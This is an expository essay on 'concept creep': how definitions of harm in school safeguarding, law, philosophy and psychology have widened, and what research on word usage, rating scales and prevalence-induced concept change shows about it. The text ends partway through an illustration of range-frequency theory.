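# Expanding Definitions of Harm and the Widening of Intervention

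## What harm means and why its definition sets the limits of protection

In everyday speech, harm means damage or injury to someone. In law, ethics and public administration, the word also identifies the situations in which one party may interfere with another. Courts, schools, doctors, regulators and parents all hold some form of mandate, a standing authority or instruction to prevent harm. Each also uses a harm concept, an often unwritten rule for sorting cases into harmful and not harmful. Many of these rules have come to cover distress, offence, unhealthy habits and even benefits that a person missed. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam named the gradual broadening of harm-related concepts "concept creep".

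### One school, four kinds of harm

Schools in England must have regard to the Department for Education's statutory guidance on protecting pupils, *Keeping children safe in education 2026* (2026), in force since 1 September. Suppose a school first reads its duty as covering only injury, then adds humiliation, then upset, and finally poor diet.

School staff have the strongest power to intervene when there is a risk of injury. The *Education and Inspections Act 2006* allows them to use reasonable force to stop a pupil from injuring anyone, including himself. For example, a teacher can pull away a boy who is about to break another's arm.

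Preventing humiliation is not among the purposes for which staff may use force. If the mockery disrupts a lesson, a teacher could use force to keep good order, but the justification would be the disorder rather than the boy's suffering. His protection comes from the Department for Education, which counts bullying as abuse between children and lists belittling and name-calling as possible emotional abuse where they are persistent and severely affect a child's emotional development. The powers here are administrative. A worried teacher speaks to the designated safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for child protection, who can arrange support within the school, begin assessing what help the family needs, or refer the case to the local authority's social workers.

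When a child is upset, the school mostly watches. The department asks staff to notice when a child withdraws from company or loses interest in things he usually likes, but warns that not every such child has a mental health problem. Staff should act on any concern at once and record it in writing. So it takes very little to prompt the mildest response, much less than it takes to call something abuse.

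Poor diet stretches the definition of harm furthest. The department treats a failure to provide adequate food as neglect only when it is persistent and likely to seriously impair the child's health or development, and a lunchbox full of crisps falls far short of that. But its definition of safeguarding also includes action to give all children "the best outcomes", and a head teacher who took those words literally could decide that an ordinary bad diet was a safeguarding matter. She would have little power to enforce that view. Under *Use of reasonable force* (2013), government advice to schools, staff could use force to search for knives, alcohol, illegal drugs or tobacco, but not for items banned only by the school's own rules. A school that banned fizzy drinks could punish a pupil for bringing one, but under that advice its staff could not use force to search him for it.

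In its 2026 guidance, the department warns staff that children may not recognise their own experiences as harmful, so the adults' definition of harm applies even when the child disagrees. The department also lists overprotection and limiting a child's exploration and learning as possible forms of emotional abuse, so a wider definition of harm can also cover the actions of adults who are trying to protect a child.

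### Harm as a wrongful setback to interests

We need an account of what harm is to explain why a broken arm belongs on the list and a bag of crisps perhaps does not. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg started from the view that to harm a person is to invade one of that person's interests. He called this the orthodox analysis among legal theorists, and he adopted it to test it on borderline cases, without claiming that it was self-evidently right.

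For Feinberg, a person has an interest in something when he has a stake in it, meaning that he stands to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. He distinguished welfare interests, which are in things that nearly any plan of life requires, such as health and enough money, from ulterior interests, which are in a person's own long-range goals, such as raising a family or writing a book. A strong want is not enough to create a stake. Football fans who have placed no bet may long for their team to win, yet few of them have a stake in the result. A want creates a stake only when it is stable and deep-rooted, and when its object is something the person can reasonably hope for and help bring about.

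Feinberg distinguished fairly sharply between the disappointment that follows a personal loss and a "loss" that consists entirely in being disappointed. He held that people are often dissatisfied or even frustrated without being harmed. A mocked boy who stops sleeping and falls behind in class has lost something he had a stake in, while a girl who is miserable for an afternoon because her team lost has not.

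It is harder to decide when a witness has been harmed. On Feinberg's account, a motorist who knocks down a stranger and drives off does not harm a passer-by, even if the passer-by is very unhappy about it. But he does harm a parent who loves the victim, because the victim's well-being is one of the parent's own ulterior interests. The *Adoption and Children Act 2002* amended the definition of harm in English child law to expressly include impairment that a child suffers from seeing or hearing the ill-treatment of another person. This is compatible with Feinberg's account because the statute requires damage to the witnessing child's own health or development, which is a welfare interest.

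In his later work on the criminal law, Feinberg added a second condition, that the law should prohibit a setback to someone's interests only if it also wrongs that person by violating their rights. People often set back one another's interests without violating any rights, for instance by winning a job that someone else wanted. *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* lists everyday hurts, from the driver who cuts in too sharply to the lover who leaves, and notes that we ordinarily treat only some of them as matters of justice. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* records that Feinberg treated offence, a disagreeable state of mind produced by someone else's conduct, as a separate ground for criminal law.

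People disagree about which rights pupils have, and under Feinberg's account anyone who believes in a right not to be upset can consistently call upset a wrongful setback. In other respects the account is narrower than most teachers would like. Feinberg held that corrupting a young child's character does not directly harm the child, so long as the child can still pursue his own interests effectively.

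### Why so much hangs on the word

The definition matters because John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over a person against their will only to prevent harm to others. He held that the person's own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason. Mill had adults in mind, so his rule does not govern schools, but a school's mandate similarly makes harm the condition for using power.

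If every bad effect is a harm, the condition excludes almost nothing. Holtug (2002) argues in *The harm principle* that a principle that counts any negative effect on a person as harm will not protect individual liberty enough. In an example from the Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, if harm means an unfulfilled desire, other people harm a religious man whenever their private conduct offends him. Feinberg similarly observed in his chapter *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* that someone who assumes all immoral conduct is socially harmful faces no dilemma over whether the law should enforce morals, since the law will then prohibit all of it anyway.

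McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, describe a scope problem with broad definitions of harm. On their reading of Mill, preventing harm is a legitimate kind of reason for coercion but never automatically a decisive one, so a broad definition does not by itself license interference. It does, however, admit reasons of the wrong kind, such as the fact that someone feels shocked. They also raise the practical worry that a manipulative person can feign offence more convincingly than harm.

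Holtug examined several welfare-based definitions and found that none produced a plausible version of the harm principle. McLeod and colleagues define harm by needs instead. Roughly, an organism is harmed when bodily damage or surrounding conditions impair its capacity to meet its needs. For citizens, harm also includes impairment of the capacity to judge what is just and to form a view of the good life. Offence alone does not count as harm under this definition, because people can be wrong about their needs and cannot acquire a need by being offended. Pain and suffering are treated as fallible signs of harm rather than harm itself. A teacher with a sobbing child may find that hard to accept, and it is doubtful that any institution for children could rely on the needs-based definition alone.

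### Three reasons why more cases come to count

The list of recognized harms can grow without any change in what people mean by harm. When doctors established that other people's tobacco smoke causes disease, people came to see smoking in a closed room as a danger rather than a nuisance. They already considered it harmful to make others ill, and had now learned that smoking near others could do that.

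Haslam describes two ways a concept of harm can widen. In vertical creep, the threshold drops and milder instances of a familiar kind of case begin to count, as when a school that used to step in after weeks of jeering now steps in after a single jibe. In horizontal creep, the concept takes in a new kind of case, as when a school that counted only blows and insults as bullying comes to include leaving a classmate out.

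Only the lower threshold and the new kind of case change the concept of harm. A simple test is to imagine giving all the current evidence to someone who still holds the old rule. The concept has changed if she understands the evidence and still doesn't consider the case harmful, but if the evidence persuades her, a fact has changed instead.

Some real changes are harder to classify. The official note to the 2002 amendment on witnessing ill-treatment calls it a clarification, which is reasonable because the law already counted impairment of a child's health or development as harm. But someone who suspects that courts before 2002 would have rejected such cases will think the amendment added a new kind of case. More recently, the 2025 edition of the school guidance included misinformation, disinformation and conspiracy theories. Parallel Parliament's *Conspiracy and Disinformation* (2025) records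 the reply of the minister, Josh MacAlister, to an MP who asked about this. He wrote that the department had added examples of content risks in response to feedback from stakeholders, and that these issues can "distort understanding" and threaten children's safety and wellbeing. If the worry is that false stories lead children into danger, researchers could check that claim, but if holding a false belief is itself the harm, the concept has widened.

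Both changes were deliberate and have dates and authors, so opponents can argue with them. But sometimes the cases that people class as harmful change even though no new facts have emerged and nobody has decided to change the rule. This drift is harder to contest because there is no decision to object to.

### What a mandate consists of

The limits of protection depend on what counts as harm, how severe the harm must be, and what the protector may do about it. The *Children Act 1989*, a central child protection statute in England and Wales, treats these separately. It defines harm as ill-treatment or the impairment of health or development. A court may act only if the harm is "significant" and attributable to, for example, the care the child is receiving. It may then place the child in the care of the local authority or under supervision.

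Each part can change without the others. The 2002 amendment specified a kind of harm without changing the word "significant" or the court's orders. Severity can also vary on its own. A child who is unlikely to reach a reasonable level of health or development without help is "in need", and the local authority must provide services. Where the authority has reasonable cause to suspect significant harm, it must make enquiries. The kind of harm may be identical in both situations, and only its severity determines whether the family is offered help or investigated. The change log on the Department for Education's web page for *Keeping children safe in education* shows that the 2021 edition added a section on "low level concerns" about staff. Schools therefore began to deal formally with smaller matters, though no one had redefined abuse. Finally, if a government let teachers use force to search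 for banned fizzy drinks, it would expand the response without changing any definition of harm.

The parts are less independent in practice than on paper. According to the Transparency Project, a group that explains family law to the public, harm is significant when it is serious enough to justify state intervention in a family's life. The threshold for intervention is thus defined in terms of intervention itself, and a judge who thinks intervention mild or helpful may find harm significant more readily. Judging severity also requires a baseline. For harm to health or development, the court compares the child with what could reasonably be expected of a similar child.

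### Eight cases under three definitions

A school might define harm narrowly, as bodily injury or illness for which another person is to blame. It might adopt Feinberg's middle definition, a wrongful setback to a pupil's interests. Or it might define harm broadly, as anything that leaves a pupil worse off, however briefly, than he could have been. The eight invented cases below show what qualifies as harm under each definition.

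| Case | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil breaks another's arm in a fight | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| A parent's smoking in the car worsens a pupil's asthma | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Months of name-calling leave a pupil sleepless and behind in class | Not harm | Harm | Harm |
| Hearing violence at home holds back a pupil's development | Not harm | Harm | Harm |
| Classmates leave a pupil out of their group for a term | Not harm | Depends | Harm |
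| A classmate's opinion in a debate upsets a pupil for an hour | Not harm | Not harm | Harm |
| A healthy pupil chooses crisps for lunch every day | Not harm | Not harm | Harm |
| A musical pupil never gets the chance of lessons | Not harm | Not harm | Harm |

An observer who did not know what smoke does to the lungs would have classified the asthma case as "not harm" under all three definitions. Evidence changed that classification without any change to the definitions. The classifications of the cases lower in the table change only when someone switches from one definition to another.

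Under the broad definition, all eight pupils suffer harm, and the school cannot use the definition to distinguish the broken arm from the upset over the debate. If the school were also allowed to use force against any harm, it could use force over the crisps. To prevent that, someone would have to set a minimum severity or restrict the response, which would bring back the distinctions that the definition had dropped.

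One entry is uncertain because the middle definition requires a wrong as well as a setback. Being alone for a term may well damage a pupil's health or schooling. It is less clear whether his classmates wronged him, because children do not obviously owe one another friendship, and an organised campaign to isolate someone looks very different from a group that never thought to invite him. Two teachers could agree on everything that happened and still fill in the cell differently.

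## Concept creep: how harm words come to cover more

A teacher who swaps the middle definition for the broad one changes several entries in that table from "not harm" to "harm." Haslam argued in *Concept Creep* (2016) that psychologists had been making smaller changes of this kind for decades, consistently broadening their definitions.

He traced the working definitions of six concepts through the academic literature. The table gives the main changes as he and his colleagues describe them.

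| Concept | Earlier use | Cases added since |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse | Physical maltreatment | Emotional maltreatment; neglect |
| Addiction | Dependence on a substance | Compulsive gambling, shopping, gaming and sex |
| Bullying | Repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child | One-off and unintended acts; shunning; online abuse; conduct between adults at work |
| Mental disorder | A smaller set of conditions | New disorders of sleep, eating and childhood; milder forms of some older ones |
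| Prejudice | Open hostility towards ethnic or racial groups | Bias against other groups; unconscious bias; condescension |
| Trauma | Physical injury | Psychological injury, including injury from fairly common events and from events that befell someone else |

Some of these changes are horizontal creep, since neglect is different in kind from a beating. Others are vertical, as when psychiatrists widened autism to include people with Asperger's syndrome, who are generally less impaired. A concept can creep in both ways at once. Haslam thought the six concepts belonged together because each describes a way of harming others or being harmed, and he attributed the widening mainly to a growing sensitivity to harm.

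Six examples of harm words that widened cannot show that harm words generally widen, because a word that had not widened would have made a poor case study. They also cannot show that harm words differ from other words in this respect. Many ordinary words have widened too ("bird" once meant a young bird). In 2019, Haslam's collaborators acknowledged that researchers had not yet systematically studied whether the pattern was specific to harm.

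### Bullying, criterion by criterion

Psychologists in the 1970s counted aggression between children as bullying only if it was intentional, repeated, and directed at a victim with less power. Dropping any of these conditions could only add cases.

Researchers loosened the requirement that bullying be intentional. Some argued that the behaviour need not always be intentional. According to an article in The Conversation, they also came to accept the recipient's perception of intent, so that a remark counts as intentional if its target believes it was. Others still required the behaviour to have a purpose, but the purpose no longer had to be to hurt. *Students’ Perceptions and Experiences of Bullying* includes Volk, Dane and Marini's 2014 definition, which describes "goal-directed" aggression that harms someone within a power imbalance. By this definition, a boy who mocks a classmate to impress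 his friends is bullying him even if he has no particular wish to cause pain.

Earlier definitions of bullying required repetition, to distinguish a campaign from a quarrel. Many researchers now count a single incident. The British conciliation service Acas, in its 2014 description of bullying at work, listed offensive, intimidating, malicious or insulting behaviour and the misuse of power, and did not require repetition.

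Bullying at first required the bully to have more power than the victim, defined as an advantage in age, size or number. Researchers extended power to include popularity and technical skill, so a small, clever child who torments a larger one online could count as a bully. Later they also began to describe aggression towards people of equal or higher standing as bullying, which meant the power requirement no longer excluded anyone.

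Haslam treats the loss of these three conditions as vertical creep, and the extension of bullying to offices, shunning and "cyber-bullying" as horizontal creep. The pupil whose classmates left him out for a term would not have been covered by the original definition, whatever they intended, because leaving someone out did not then count as aggression.

Children, however, never seem to have held the strict definition. Medical Xpress (2020) describes research by Tracy Vaillancourt of the University of Ottawa, who asked children and young people to define bullying. Only 1.7% mentioned intent, 6% repetition and 26% an imbalance of power, while 92% emphasised aggressive behaviour, even when it happened once. Researchers who dropped these conditions may therefore have moved closer to how pupils already used the word. By counting shunning as bullying, they probably moved further away, since children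 tend to equate bullying with direct physical aggression. A history of psychologists' definitions can mislead anyone who takes it as a history of what everybody meant.

### Trauma, from head wounds to bad news

The word "trauma" comes from the Greek for a wound, and for most of its history doctors used it for damage to the body. Haslam and McGrath (2020), in *The Creeping Concept of Trauma*, date its psychological sense to the late nineteenth century, when Sigmund Freud and Pierre Janet proposed that a terrible event could injure the mind without damaging tissue. This was horizontal creep by analogy. Psychiatry as a whole was slow to follow. The first edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), published in 1952, uses "trauma" and related words 76 times, almost always in connection with head injuries, and advises psychiatrists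 against diagnosing a "traumatic neurosis".

The third edition, DSM-III, reversed that in 1980 by introducing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). To receive the diagnosis, a patient needed certain symptoms and had to have personally experienced a qualifying event, one "outside the range of usual human experience". Rape, assault, combat, natural disasters and car accidents typically qualified, but bereavement, chronic illness and marital conflict did not, however badly they affected the patient.

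Psychiatrists relaxed both restrictions in the revisions of 1987 and 1994. They put more weight on how distressed the person had been and less on how extreme the event was by an outside standard. They also counted events that had befallen friends or relatives, whether the patient saw them or heard about them afterwards. The 1994 edition even counted events that happened to strangers, which Haslam and McGrath call an oversight, and the Association corrected it in 2013. By one estimate from 2001, 89.6% of Americans had lived through a traumatic event as the manual then defined it. A person still needed the symptoms to have PTSD, so the wider definition let many more people meet the first requirement for a diagnosis but did not determine how many would meet the rest.

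Haslam and McGrath class the inclusion of indirect events as vertical creep because such events involve the person less. They class "cultural trauma", the idea that a people can remain traumatized by a historical atrocity, as horizontal creep because it moves the injury from an individual to a group. Their first classification is easy to dispute. Learning of a daughter's murder is hardly a milder version of being mugged, and one could reasonably call it a new kind of case. The line between vertical and horizontal creep is less sharp than the names suggest, so any claim that one has outpaced the other is also uncertain.

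### Measuring breadth in text

Reading old definitions relies heavily on the reader's judgement, so Haslam and several colleagues turned to large collections of text. Word frequency is the easiest thing to measure. The share of words in Google's collection of digitised books that were "trauma" roughly tripled between 1970 and 2000. In the abstracts of psychology papers, its share was almost 25 times greater in 2018 than in the 1970s. But people may write more about something without changing their idea of what it is, for example because of a war or a new research grant.

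Researchers study the meanings of words using word vectors. A program processes millions of sentences and assigns each word a list of numbers, called a vector, adjusting the lists until words that appear in similar contexts have similar numbers. "Heroin" and "opiate", for example, end up with similar vectors. Researchers measure how similar two vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when they have nothing in common.

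Vylomova and Haslam (2021), in *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, used such vectors to measure how varied a word's surroundings were in each decade. They drew 50 random sentences containing the word, or as few as 20 where it was rare. For each sentence they averaged the vectors of up to nine words on either side, which gave one vector, s, to represent that use. They then compared every sentence with every other and took the average:

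mean similarity = average over all pairs of (sᵢ · sⱼ) / (|sᵢ| |sⱼ|)

They repeated the draw ten times to reduce the effect of chance. A low mean similarity indicates a broad word. Suppose four sentences about bullying all concern playgrounds, and each pair has a similarity of 0.8, so the mean is 0.8. If two of the four concern offices instead, and the similarity between a playground sentence and an office sentence is only 0.3, then two pairs score 0.8 and four score 0.3, and the mean falls to about 0.47.

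Each decade contributes roughly the same number of sentences, so a word does not score as broader merely because authors use it more. Frequency can still affect the score, however. Vylomova and Haslam suspected that "harassment" looked so narrow in the 1980s partly because the abstracts contained few examples of it. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) also records frequency separately from the dimensions of meaning.

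The main dataset contains more than 800,000 abstracts from 875 psychology journals, published from 1970 onwards. Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019), in *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*, applied an earlier version of the method to these abstracts, starting with the 1980s because there was too little older material. They found that "addiction", "bullying" and "harassment" had broadened since the 1990s, as Haslam had predicted, but that "trauma" had stayed about as broad and "prejudice" had narrowed somewhat.

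The vectors also show which words moved closer together. In the abstracts of the 1980s, the nearest neighbours of "addiction" included heroin, narcotics and methadone. By the 2010s they included the internet, gaming and cybersex. "Trauma" moved away from "physical" and towards "psychological" and "stress". Such a shift is a real change in use, but it need not broaden a word's meaning, since a word can lose old uses as fast as it gains new ones. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021), in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, later wrote that text studies had shown "trauma" growing broader in academic writing. They drew on more than one study, but in both of Vylomova's analyses of the abstracts its breadth hardly changed.

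Haslam had also supposed that wider meanings start among academics and spread to the public. Vylomova and Haslam tested this on about 250,000 American texts from fiction, newspapers, magazines, television and speech, excluding academic journals. Changes in these general texts were weaker than in psychology. "Addiction" was still associated with alcohol, heroin and painkillers in the 2010s, and "bullying" scarcely changed. "Prejudice" kept broadening in the general texts while it narrowed in psychology. Change was not steady within psychology either, where "bullying" broadened from the 1990s to the 2000s and then narrowed. In both collections, most of the words shifted furthest between the 1980s and the 1990s and less in each decade after that, which gives little support to the idea that concept creep is accelerating.

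The measure can show a word's meaning broadening when only the research topics have changed. Sentences about bullying become more varied when researchers study its genetics or its cost to employers, even if they all use the 1970s definition. The measure also mostly picks up horizontal change, as Vylomova and colleagues pointed out, so it is poor at detecting whether a word has come to cover milder cases.

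### Have anxiety and depression become milder words?

Naomi Baes and others devised a different index for vertical creep, which Yu Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023) applied to "anxiety" and "depression" in *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized*. They collected the five words on either side of each occurrence and looked up how unpleasant and how agitating ordinary Americans had rated each of those words in an earlier study. They added the two ratings into a score from 2 to 18, then averaged the scores for each year from 1970 to 2018. They reasoned that if people had begun using "depression" for everyday sadness, the words around it should have become milder over time. Baes and her colleagues had already found this pattern for "trauma" in the psychology abstracts.

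The words appearing near "anxiety" and "depression" became harsher, both in psychology abstracts and in general American text. The trend was strongest for "anxiety" in the abstracts, where time accounted for 73% of the variation in yearly scores, compared with 15% for "depression". Much of the change came from clinical vocabulary. In the 1970s the most common words near "anxiety" in the abstracts were "test", "state" and "measure", in that order. By the 2010s they were "depression", "disorder" and "symptom".

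Xiao and colleagues concluded that their evidence went against a decline in severity and supported pathologisation, meaning that people increasingly frame the two states as illness. It is hard to tell from this result whether the concepts have crept, because the index scores the words that appear near a term, not the cases the term describes. The nearby words would become harsher if psychologists had stopped writing about nervous students and written about psychiatric patients instead, in which case the cases really would be more severe, but also if they had begun to describe nervous students as having a disorder while the cases stayed mild.

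The distinction matters for health statistics. A newer computational study, *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression*, relates the problem to the "prevalence inflation hypothesis", which holds that part of the recorded rise in mental illness reflects a growing readiness to interpret and diagnose experiences as disorder. On this account, high estimates then motivate awareness campaigns, which encourage more people to interpret their troubles that way. To judge whether a population is becoming more ill, an analyst therefore has to know whether the word's meaning has changed.

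### How widely different people draw the line

McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, measured how broadly individuals apply harm concepts, which word counts do not measure. They wrote 66 short stories about borderline cases of bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. In one, fifteen-year-old Danny moves to another state for his father's job and finds it hard to make friends at his new school. In another, Sara dreads public speaking so much that she asks her school to post her diploma. In a third, Dolly is in a shopping mall near closing time and clutches her purse without realising it when two African American men walk towards her. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that Danny's story was an example of trauma, Sara's of mental disorder and Dolly's of prejudice. A person's concept breadth is their average rating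 across the stories.

McGrath and Haslam used 350 American workers on Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks to cut the stories down to 40, ten for each concept. They then tested the scale on another 301 of these workers and on 341 psychology undergraduates in Australia. People who defined one concept broadly tended to define the others broadly too. Correlations between the four parts ranged from 0.23 to 0.50 across the three groups, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between bullying and mental disorder is more telling because the two seem to have so little in common.

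A general tendency to define categories broadly does not explain the pattern. The researchers measured this tendency with questions such as whether yeast is an animal and whether chess is a sport. It had a modest positive correlation with harm breadth among the American workers (0.22) and a small negative one among the students (−0.12).

Liberal politics correlated with broader harm concepts, at 0.40 among the American workers but only 0.16 among the students. Squaring these correlations shows that politics could account for 16% of the differences in breadth among the workers and under 3% among the students. Among the students, sympathy for people in distress correlated with breadth at 0.21, but skill at seeing things from another person's viewpoint did not correlate with it. Women had somewhat broader concepts than men in both groups. When McGrath and Haslam analyzed the students' characteristics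 together, neither politics nor sympathy independently predicted breadth.

They had expected older people to hold narrower concepts, because older people had learned the words when their meanings were narrower. The correlation with age was −0.10 among the American workers, too small to distinguish from chance. They did not test age among the students, nearly all of whom were young, and they warned that 65-year-olds who do paid tasks online may differ from most people their age.

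These are differences between people at one moment, and they would look the same if the concepts had never changed. If tender-hearted people in every generation since 1920 had applied the concepts broadly and tougher people had applied them narrowly, in constant proportions, a 2020 survey would still find all the correlations that McGrath and Haslam found. The age result is also inconclusive. It counts against the idea that each new generation brings a wider concept with it, but a concept could widen greatly without leaving a gap between old and young if people of every age revised their usage together. To observe change directly, researchers would have to put the same 40 stories to comparable groups many years apart.

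The link with liberal politics also depends on which concepts researchers choose. Bullying, prejudice and trauma are typically more salient for people on the left. *Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right* describes a test of categories that matter more to conservatives, including sexual deviance, terrorism and personal responsibility, and reports evidence of a similar pattern, with people on the right holding the broader versions. This is again a comparison between people, so it is better evidence that both sides apply some concepts broadly than that both sets of concepts have grown.

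Evidence of expanding concepts on the right consists mainly of examples. Persuasion, an online magazine, discusses "critical race theory", originally the name of a school of legal scholarship on race. Conservative activists stretched the label, and Republican legislators in several American states then proposed or passed laws to keep critical race theory out of schools. The magazine argues that many of those laws restrict much more than even a very broad understanding of the theory would cover. In this account, the activists widened the term on purpose, whereas Haslam mostly describes gradual change.

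### The same patients under successive manuals

Diagnoses made in 1980 are hard to compare with diagnoses made in 2013 because both the patients and the rules have changed. Fabiano and Haslam avoided this problem in a 2020 meta-analysis, a pooling of earlier studies, by using only studies in which the same people had been assessed under successive editions of the DSM. If a later edition is looser, more of the same people should qualify for a diagnosis. This method isolates a change in the concept better than counting words does.

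Haslam and colleagues report that a meta-analysis found no general loosening of psychiatric diagnosis from DSM-III in 1980 to DSM-5 in 2013, although critics had said for years that the manual was turning ordinary life into illness. Particular diagnoses did expand, with strong evidence for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, autism, and some eating and substance use disorders. Earlier researchers had reported a broader trend based on the wording of the criteria. Wording may be a poor guide here, since a criterion can be worded more leniently and still admit few additional people.

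The meta-analysis is the most serious evidence against the thesis, and it comes from the thesis's own author. In the same year, Haslam and McGrath wrote that successive editions had "relentlessly" broadened the concept of mental disorder, by lowering some thresholds and by adding new areas of illness. The meta-analysis does not contradict the claim about new areas, because comparing old and new criteria for the same disorder cannot detect disorders that the old manual did not contain. Haslam and colleagues suggest that such additions may have mattered more than lower thresholds. In official psychiatry, the evidence that thresholds have fallen (vertical creep) is now limited to a handful of diagnoses, while the evidence for horizontal creep is the growing number of disorders listed.

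Haslam and McGrath think the public's idea of trauma has often changed more dramatically than the manual's official criteria. Some clinicians now distinguish "big-T" Trauma, the psychiatric kind, from the "small-t" trauma of ordinary conversation.

### Progress or inflation?

Haslam called the implications of concept creep ambivalent, and he and McGrath insist that they are not saying "trauma" has stretched too far. Still, McBain (2022) reports in *How "trauma" became a front in the culture war* that the idea quickly entered political argument, which surprised Haslam.

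Wider concepts of harm draw attention to overlooked suffering. Once researchers treated neglect as abuse, a child who had been left unfed but never hit could be recognised as abused. Compulsive gamblers could ask for treatment, and employees could call a domineering manager a bully and expect to be taken seriously. But Haslam warned that wider concepts might turn everyday experience into pathology and encourage "virtuous but impotent victimhood". He and his colleagues add that people may react too harshly to minor wrongs, speak less freely, and come to see the world as made up of victims and villains. It is also disputed whether wider concepts make individuals less resilient.

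Those who regard the change as moral learning start from the favourable examples. They think societies are becoming aware of harms they used to ignore or tolerate, and that the new definitions reflect this awareness. Their argument is good where the new cases share whatever made the old ones matter. People objected to beating children because it hurt them and damaged their development. Neglect and persistent humiliation can do the same, so a person who left them out was misapplying her own principle. Similarly, Haslam and McGrath acknowledge that the psychiatrists who revised the definition of a traumatic event reasoned from evidence about which events tend to produce the symptoms.

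That argument works poorly when a new case shares a name with the old ones but hardly resembles them in effect, and a lonely first term at a new school, with nothing more, is closer to that kind of case. It also doesn't answer the worry about trivialising severe cases, because a word can lose force even when a new case deserves to be included. Xiao and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that when "trauma" takes on a broader meaning, people may judge trauma to be less severe and less important to society. If so, including Danny may lead people to take the trauma of the soldier and the rape survivor less seriously.

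Defenders of broad concepts can reply that cases should be graded by severity rather than excluded, much as clinicians distinguish "big-T" from "small-t" trauma. Grading would answer much of the objection if people used the grades. But in headlines, school policies and survey questions, the word usually appears without a grade, so readers have to guess which one the writer meant.

The two camps do not divide neatly along political lines. Liberals generally welcome wider concepts of prejudice, bullying and abuse. Yet Haslam and colleagues point out that much of the criticism of expanding psychiatric diagnosis has come from the left, where critics blame drug companies and oppressive institutions. A reader may be glad that psychologists recognise prejudice in Dolly's tightened grip on her purse and still be dismayed that anyone would call Sara's dread of the stage a disorder.

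## Why harm concepts widen

Old definitions and word counts can show that a concept has widened, but reveal little about why. Haslam, Dakin and colleagues (2020), in *Harm inflation*, name three possible causes: people have become more sensitive to harm, severe harm has become rarer, and some people redefine harm on purpose for political ends. Haslam's group has also suggested that a harm word's meaning widens partly because people use the word more. Most of the experimental evidence concerns rarity.

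### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical proposals

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) studied how people apply a category when clear examples of it become scarce. In their first study, Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, ranging from very purple to very blue, and pressed a key to label each one "blue" or "not blue". The computer drew half of the first 200 dots from the bluer end of the range. It kept that share constant for some students and reduced it in steps for the others, to 6% from the 351st dot onwards.

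By the end, students who saw few blue dots were calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a steady mixture judged the dots as they had at the start. This is prevalence-induced concept change, the tendency to widen a category when clear instances of it become rare. Six further studies varied the procedure.

| What the experimenters did | People analysed | Result |
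|---|---|---|
| Made blue dots rare | 21 | "Blue" widened |
| Made blue dots rare and warned students beforehand | 39 | "Blue" widened |
| Made blue dots rare, asked some students to answer consistently, and offered some of those a prize | 91 | "Blue" widened in all these groups |
| Made blue dots rare suddenly | 37 | "Blue" widened about as much as after a gradual fall |
| Made blue dots more common | 22 | "Blue" narrowed |
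| Made threatening faces rare | 48 | "Threat" widened |
| Made unethical research proposals rare | 84 | "Unethical" widened |

In the face study, students judged 800 times whether the person on the screen was a threat. The images came from a set of 60 artificial faces, blended in small steps from the least to the most threatening according to earlier raters. As the threatening faces became rare, students began to see threats in faces they had previously judged harmless.

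In the last study, which comes closest to the work of a real institution, students played members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments on volunteers. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it was a natural remedy for itching, and record their reaction when it made them itch. For some students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals at the end than at the beginning, while students who saw a constant mixture did not.

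Some of these samples are very small. The first study had about ten students in each group. Because each student made a thousand judgements, that is enough to show that a shift occurs, but not how common it is in the population. The finding about payment is also weaker than it sounds. The prize was $10 for each of the five most consistent participants, and the students who could win it shifted less than those who had received no special instructions. Students whom the experimenters merely asked to be consistent shifted more. This does not show that a professional with a career at stake would shift as much.

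Other researchers have since reproduced the colour result, including in the two experiments in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*. The effect on social and moral judgements varies more. According to Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, people who see fewer overweight bodies begin to judge some average bodies as overweight. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that this seems to happen with women's bodies but not men's. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* reports that older adults are less susceptible than younger ones, with both colours and ethical judgements, perhaps partly because they tend to repeat their previous answers. Most participants in the original studies were around twenty, so those studies probably overstate the effect for the older people who usually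 run schools or sit on ethics boards.

The experiments also model vertical creep better than horizontal creep. Every dot, face or proposal had a place on a single scale, and participants moved their threshold along it. A school that begins to punish a single jibe after years of declining violence could be doing the same thing. But the experiments do not explain why psychologists extended bullying from playgrounds to offices, since a manager's domineering behaviour differs from a boy's physical aggression in kind, not just in severity.

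### How a case can become worse without changing

One explanation for these results comes from range-frequency theory, which Allen Parducci developed half a century earlier, in the 1960s. In this theory, people judge a case by comparing it with others they have met, considering both where it falls between the mildest and the most extreme and how many of the others it exceeds. When severe cases become rare, a middling case exceeds a larger share of the remaining cases, so people judge it more severe.

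The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a school records 100 incidents, with ten at each level of severity from 1 to 10. The teachers' judgement of an incident is the average of two figures:

range position = (severity − lowest severity) / (highest severity − lowest severity)

rank = share of incidents that are milder, plus half the share that are equally severe

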